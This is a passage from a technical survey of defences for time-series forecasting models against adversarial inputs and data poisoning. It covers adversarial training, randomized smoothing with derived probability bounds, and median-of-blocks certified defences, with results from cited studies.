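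Whether this loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. The call volumes lie between 0 and 1, so a squared error can hardly exceed 1, and even a perfect defence can't reduce the squared error of an attacked forecast by more than about 1. Adversarial training adds 0.0336 to the error of every clean forecast, so it can't lower the average squared error unless attackers alter more than about 3% of the inputs.

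Ilbert and Zhang propose a combination that sacrifices less accuracy on clean data. A classifier flags windows that look altered, a second network tries to restore them, and the ordinary forecaster then makes the predictions. The error on clean data was only 0.0190, although the classifier wrongly flagged 39% of clean windows. Under attack, the error was up to 2.33 times lower than with adversarial training, except when the attacker altered every sequence. However, they computed the attack against the ordinary forecaster alone. An attacker who knew about the classifier could look for changes that it would also miss.

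#### Attacks that weren't used in training

Tang and colleagues trained each model on one of three attack templates: scaling a stretch of hours, ramping the values up and down again, or scaling random hours. Each model also beat the ordinary one against the other two kinds of attack, at least when the attack was strong. But every attack in these comparisons raised the loads, as did the chosen training examples, so a model that had only learned to forecast lower would also do well. Such a model could do worse than an ordinary one against an attacker who lowers the recorded loads to cause a blackout.

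Xu and Teng found that training against one attack gave some protection against milder ones. Their model trained on gaps filled with zeros also handled gaps filled with average values better than the model trained on average values did. Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, report that adversarial training and related hardening cut forecast errors by 72% for household electricity and 95% for the time until a hard disk fails. They describe this kind of defence as training on the noise that the attacker plans to use, so the figures don't show how well it works against other attacks.

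### Averaging over noisy copies of the input

*Randomized smoothing* can protect a model without retraining it. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, adapted it to forecasting from work on image classifiers:

1. Add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the input window.
2. Draw a forecast from the model for this noisy copy.
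3. Repeat many times and use all the draws together as the forecast distribution.

Suppose the smoothed model gives a probability q that demand will stay below 100 megawatts. An attacker then changes the window by a total Euclidean size d, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The smoothed probability must stay between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − d/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + d/σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. This holds for any model, however erratic.

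To see why, let t be the position of a noisy copy along the direction of the attack. It follows a bell curve centred on 0 before the attack and on d afterwards. Nothing changes in the other directions. The attack makes low values of t rarer and high ones more common, so it does the most damage to a model that predicts the event with certainty when t is below some cutoff c and never predicts it above c. For the smoothed probability to be q before the attack, the cutoff must satisfy

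Φ(c/σ) = q, so c = σΦ⁻¹(q)

After the attack, the probability that t lies below c is

Φ((c − d)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − d/σ)

No other model with the same q can lose more. The upper limit follows in the same way from a model that predicts the event only for high values of t. If q is 0.95, the limits are:

| Size of the change | Lowest possible probability | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| σ/2 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
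| σ | 0.74 | 0.996 |
| 2σ | 0.36 | 0.9999 |
| 3σ | 0.09 | above 0.9999 |

The forecaster has to estimate q from a limited number of noisy copies. If 950 of 1,000 draws are below 100 megawatts, a cautious estimate of q is about 0.94, which lowers the first limit from 0.87 to 0.85.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

Smoothing can limit how much a forecast's probabilities change without reducing how far the forecast moves. It turns a random walk forecast, which repeats the latest value, into a bell curve around that value. If the latest value is 20 units too high, the whole curve moves up by 20 units. Its probabilities change slowly only if σ is large, which makes the curve wide and the forecast vague. This example reaches the limits above exactly, so tighter limits would require knowing more about the model. For any linear model, the noise averages out and smoothing leaves the average forecast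 unchanged. Smoothing can reduce the shift in the average forecast only for nonlinear models, such as neural networks.

Smoothing alone cannot usefully limit the effect of one huge spike. In the earlier window with a standard deviation of 5, a misplaced decimal point turned 55 into 550, an error of 495. With σ = 5, this error is 99σ and the lower limit is practically zero. Raising σ to 990 would restore the lower limit to 0.87, but the added noise would hide the readings. Clipping the spike at 75 reduces the error to 20, which is still 4σ and gives a lower limit of only 0.01. Smoothing therefore complements clipping, which removes the most extreme part of an error, but moderately large errors can get past both.

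Small changes also add up across a window. If an attacker changes each of 128 values by 0.1σ, the combined change has a Euclidean size of 1.13σ and the lower limit falls to 0.70. With 512 values, the limit falls to 0.27. The guarantee is useless for an AI weather model, because a change of 0.07 units in each of ten million inputs, roughly the budget of the attack on GenCast, has a Euclidean size of about 220 units. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness doesn't yet imply that a model is secure.

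#### Tests on forecasts

Yoon and colleagues tested smoothing on DeepAR, a neural forecaster, with data that included exchange rates, road traffic and electricity use. The noise used for smoothing had a standard deviation of half of each value. Smoothing reduced the error under moderate and strong attacks in most cases, but sometimes slightly increased it under weak ones. Training the model on inputs with less noise, with a standard deviation of a tenth of each value, tended to help more and to improve accuracy on clean data.

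They also tested one false value at the end of the window, ranging from a tenth to ten times the true value. They added noise only to this new value and to the forecasts that the model feeds back into itself. When the error was large, this often kept the new forecasts closer to those made before the false value arrived. However, this consistency doesn't establish accuracy, because a model that ignored every new value would also be perfectly consistent but would miss every real jump.

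Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, compared several defences on groups of ten related series. Their attacker leaves the target series alone and falsifies some of the other nine. The table shows quantile losses, where lower is better:

| Data and number of falsified series | No defence | Noisy training | Noisy training and smoothing | Adversarial training |
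|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, 0 | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| Traffic, 9 | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Electricity, 0 | 0.291 | 0.237 | 0.224 | 0.234 |
| Electricity, 1 | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| Electricity, 3 | 0.725 | 0.574 | 0.458 | 0.808 |
| Electricity, 9 | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |

Adversarial training worked very well on the traffic data. With nine series falsified, its loss was lower than the undefended model's loss on clean data. The attack on the traffic data also differed from the one simulated in training, so the protection carried over to some extent. Results on the electricity data were erratic. All three defences made the forecast worse when the attacker could falsify one series, and adversarial training also made it worse when the attacker could falsify three.

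None of the defences reduced clean accuracy here, unlike in the studies of load and phone calls. Perhaps the undefended model had overfitted its training data, and the noise or simulated attacks corrected that. The averaging step added little to noisy training in most rows. It does provide a guarantee, but the one Liu and colleagues prove is loose. For ten series, it allows a probability to change by up to 3.2 × d/σ, about eight times the limits derived above, which hold for any number of series.

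#### Newer guarantees

Planners often need a guarantee for the average forecast instead of a probability. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, show that the average stays within ε of its original value for any change up to the size

R = σ × √ln(1 + ε²/C)

where C is the variance of the forecasts across the noisy copies. If they have a standard deviation of 2 megawatts and the planner can tolerate a shift of 2 megawatts, R is about 0.83σ. A tighter version also uses the slope of the smoothed model.

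They tested it on images, including a task in which the model estimates how far a handwritten digit has been rotated. An attack found a harmful change within its size limit for 82 of 100 images, and the smallest one it found was on average 3.4 times as large as the guaranteed size. For two images, the attack succeeded within the guaranteed size. This can happen because the method estimates C and the slope from random samples, so its guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

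Researchers have also applied smoothing to forecasts of how people and vehicles move. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) describes smoothing as a defense that needs no retraining. *TrajRS* (2026) certifies that pedestrians' predicted paths stay within a safe distance of their true paths. This certification requires knowing the true path, so it is useful for testing a model but can't be applied to a live forecast.

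A forecaster could in principle smooth a time-series foundation model in the same way, but using 1,000 noisy copies of the input would mean running the model 1,000 times per forecast. Zhang and colleagues, who attacked six such models, left adversarial training and certified defences to future work. Nobody seems to have published a test of a certified defence on such a model since.

### Separate blocks and a median

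Smoothing a model's inputs does nothing about false values in its training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, use the median's high breakdown point for that. They adapted a voting method for classifiers that Levine and Feizi had introduced in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020):

1. Divide the training data into an odd number of separate blocks.
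2. Train one model on each block.
3. Use the median of the models' forecasts.

Suppose 11 models trained on clean blocks forecast 91, 94, 96, 97, 99, 100, 101, 103, 104, 107 and 112 megawatts. An attacker who corrupts a block may be able to make its model forecast anything, but can't affect the others. The median can then move only this far:

| Corrupted blocks | Possible median |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
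| 1 | 99 to 101 |
| 2 | 97 to 103 |
| 3 | 96 to 104 |
| 4 | 94 to 107 |
| 5 | 91 to 112 |
| 6 or more | no limit |

The median can exceed 112 only if at least six forecasts do, and an attacker with five blocks controls only five. For any other limit, the forecaster can find how many blocks could be corrupted without pushing the median above it by counting the forecasts at or below the limit and subtracting six. Nine of the 11 forecasts are at most 105, so corrupting three blocks can't push the median above 105. The guarantee holds for any kind of model, however the attacker alters the data.

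#### The cost in data

The guarantee depends on how many blocks are corrupted, and a block counts as corrupted if it contains even one false row. With 11 models, six false rows in six different blocks therefore void the guarantee, even if the dataset has a million rows. The forecast may still be fine, since one false row rarely ruins a model. To keep the guarantee when any 1% of the rows could be false, the forecaster needs slightly more than two blocks for every false row, which leaves fewer than 50 rows per block.

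Many models can't learn from so little data. The benchmark load regression has 289 variables, so two years of hourly data (17,520 rows) could train at most 59 models, each with barely more rows than variables. Even if all 59 forecasts were acceptable, the guarantee would cover only 29 false rows, or 0.17% of the data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) suggests estimating the largest practical number of models by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs.

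Hammoudeh and Lowd get stronger guarantees from the same data by calculating how many corrupted rows it would take to push each model past the limit, instead of assuming that one is enough. They also apply the median to nearest-neighbour methods, which forecast from the most similar past cases. At best, they could guarantee that 50% of test predictions would be accurate with 1% of the training data corrupted, and 30% with 4% corrupted.

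#### Blocks of a time series

The guarantee holds only if the blocks share no data. Training windows overlap, so if a forecaster creates the windows first and then assigns them at random to 11 models, a false value will almost certainly reach all 11. To keep the blocks separate, the forecaster has to divide the series first and discard every window that crosses a boundary.

Dividing ten years of hourly data into 11 long blocks gives each model about 11 months, so every model misses about a month of the calendar. Cutting the series into 28-day pieces and assigning them to the models in turn gives each model a mix of seasons. But if each window has 96 input and 96 target steps, this discards 28% of the windows, because a 28-day piece of 672 hours has only 481 complete ones.

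Other shared steps can also spread corruption. If the forecaster scales all the data by one mean and standard deviation, a single spike affects every model. A poisoned pretrained model also affects all 11 models if they all start from it.

The median also does not help when corruption reaches most of the training blocks. BackTime plants its backdoor at moments throughout the training series, so every long block would probably contain part of it. A sensor that reads too high for most of the ten years would also corrupt most of the blocks. At forecast time, all 11 models receive the same latest values, so the median gives no guarantee against an input attack.

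#### Overlapping blocks and newer certificates

In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) let models share data in a controlled way. This increased the share of certified image classifications by up to 4.77 percentage points with no loss of clean accuracy. But sharing lets one false row affect several models. If each block trains three of 11 models, corrupting two blocks can affect six models, enough to void the guarantee. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that overlapping blocks usually need several times as many models to give a better guarantee than separate blocks, and that calculating the exact guarantee can be very hard.

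More recent work extends certification to other kinds of training and attack. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) considers attackers who adapt their poison as a model learns from a stream of new data, a setting similar to refitting a forecasting model every night. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) encodes the attacker's changes and every training step in one optimization problem. This can determine exactly whether an attack within the budget could succeed, but only for one training run with fixed starting values and data order. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) certifies robustness to backdoor attacks.

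None of these seems to have led to a certified poisoning defence for neural time-series forecasters, or to a test on a foundation model. Applying the median method to a foundation model would be expensive, because developers would have to divide the pretraining data into 11 blocks and pretrain 11 models.
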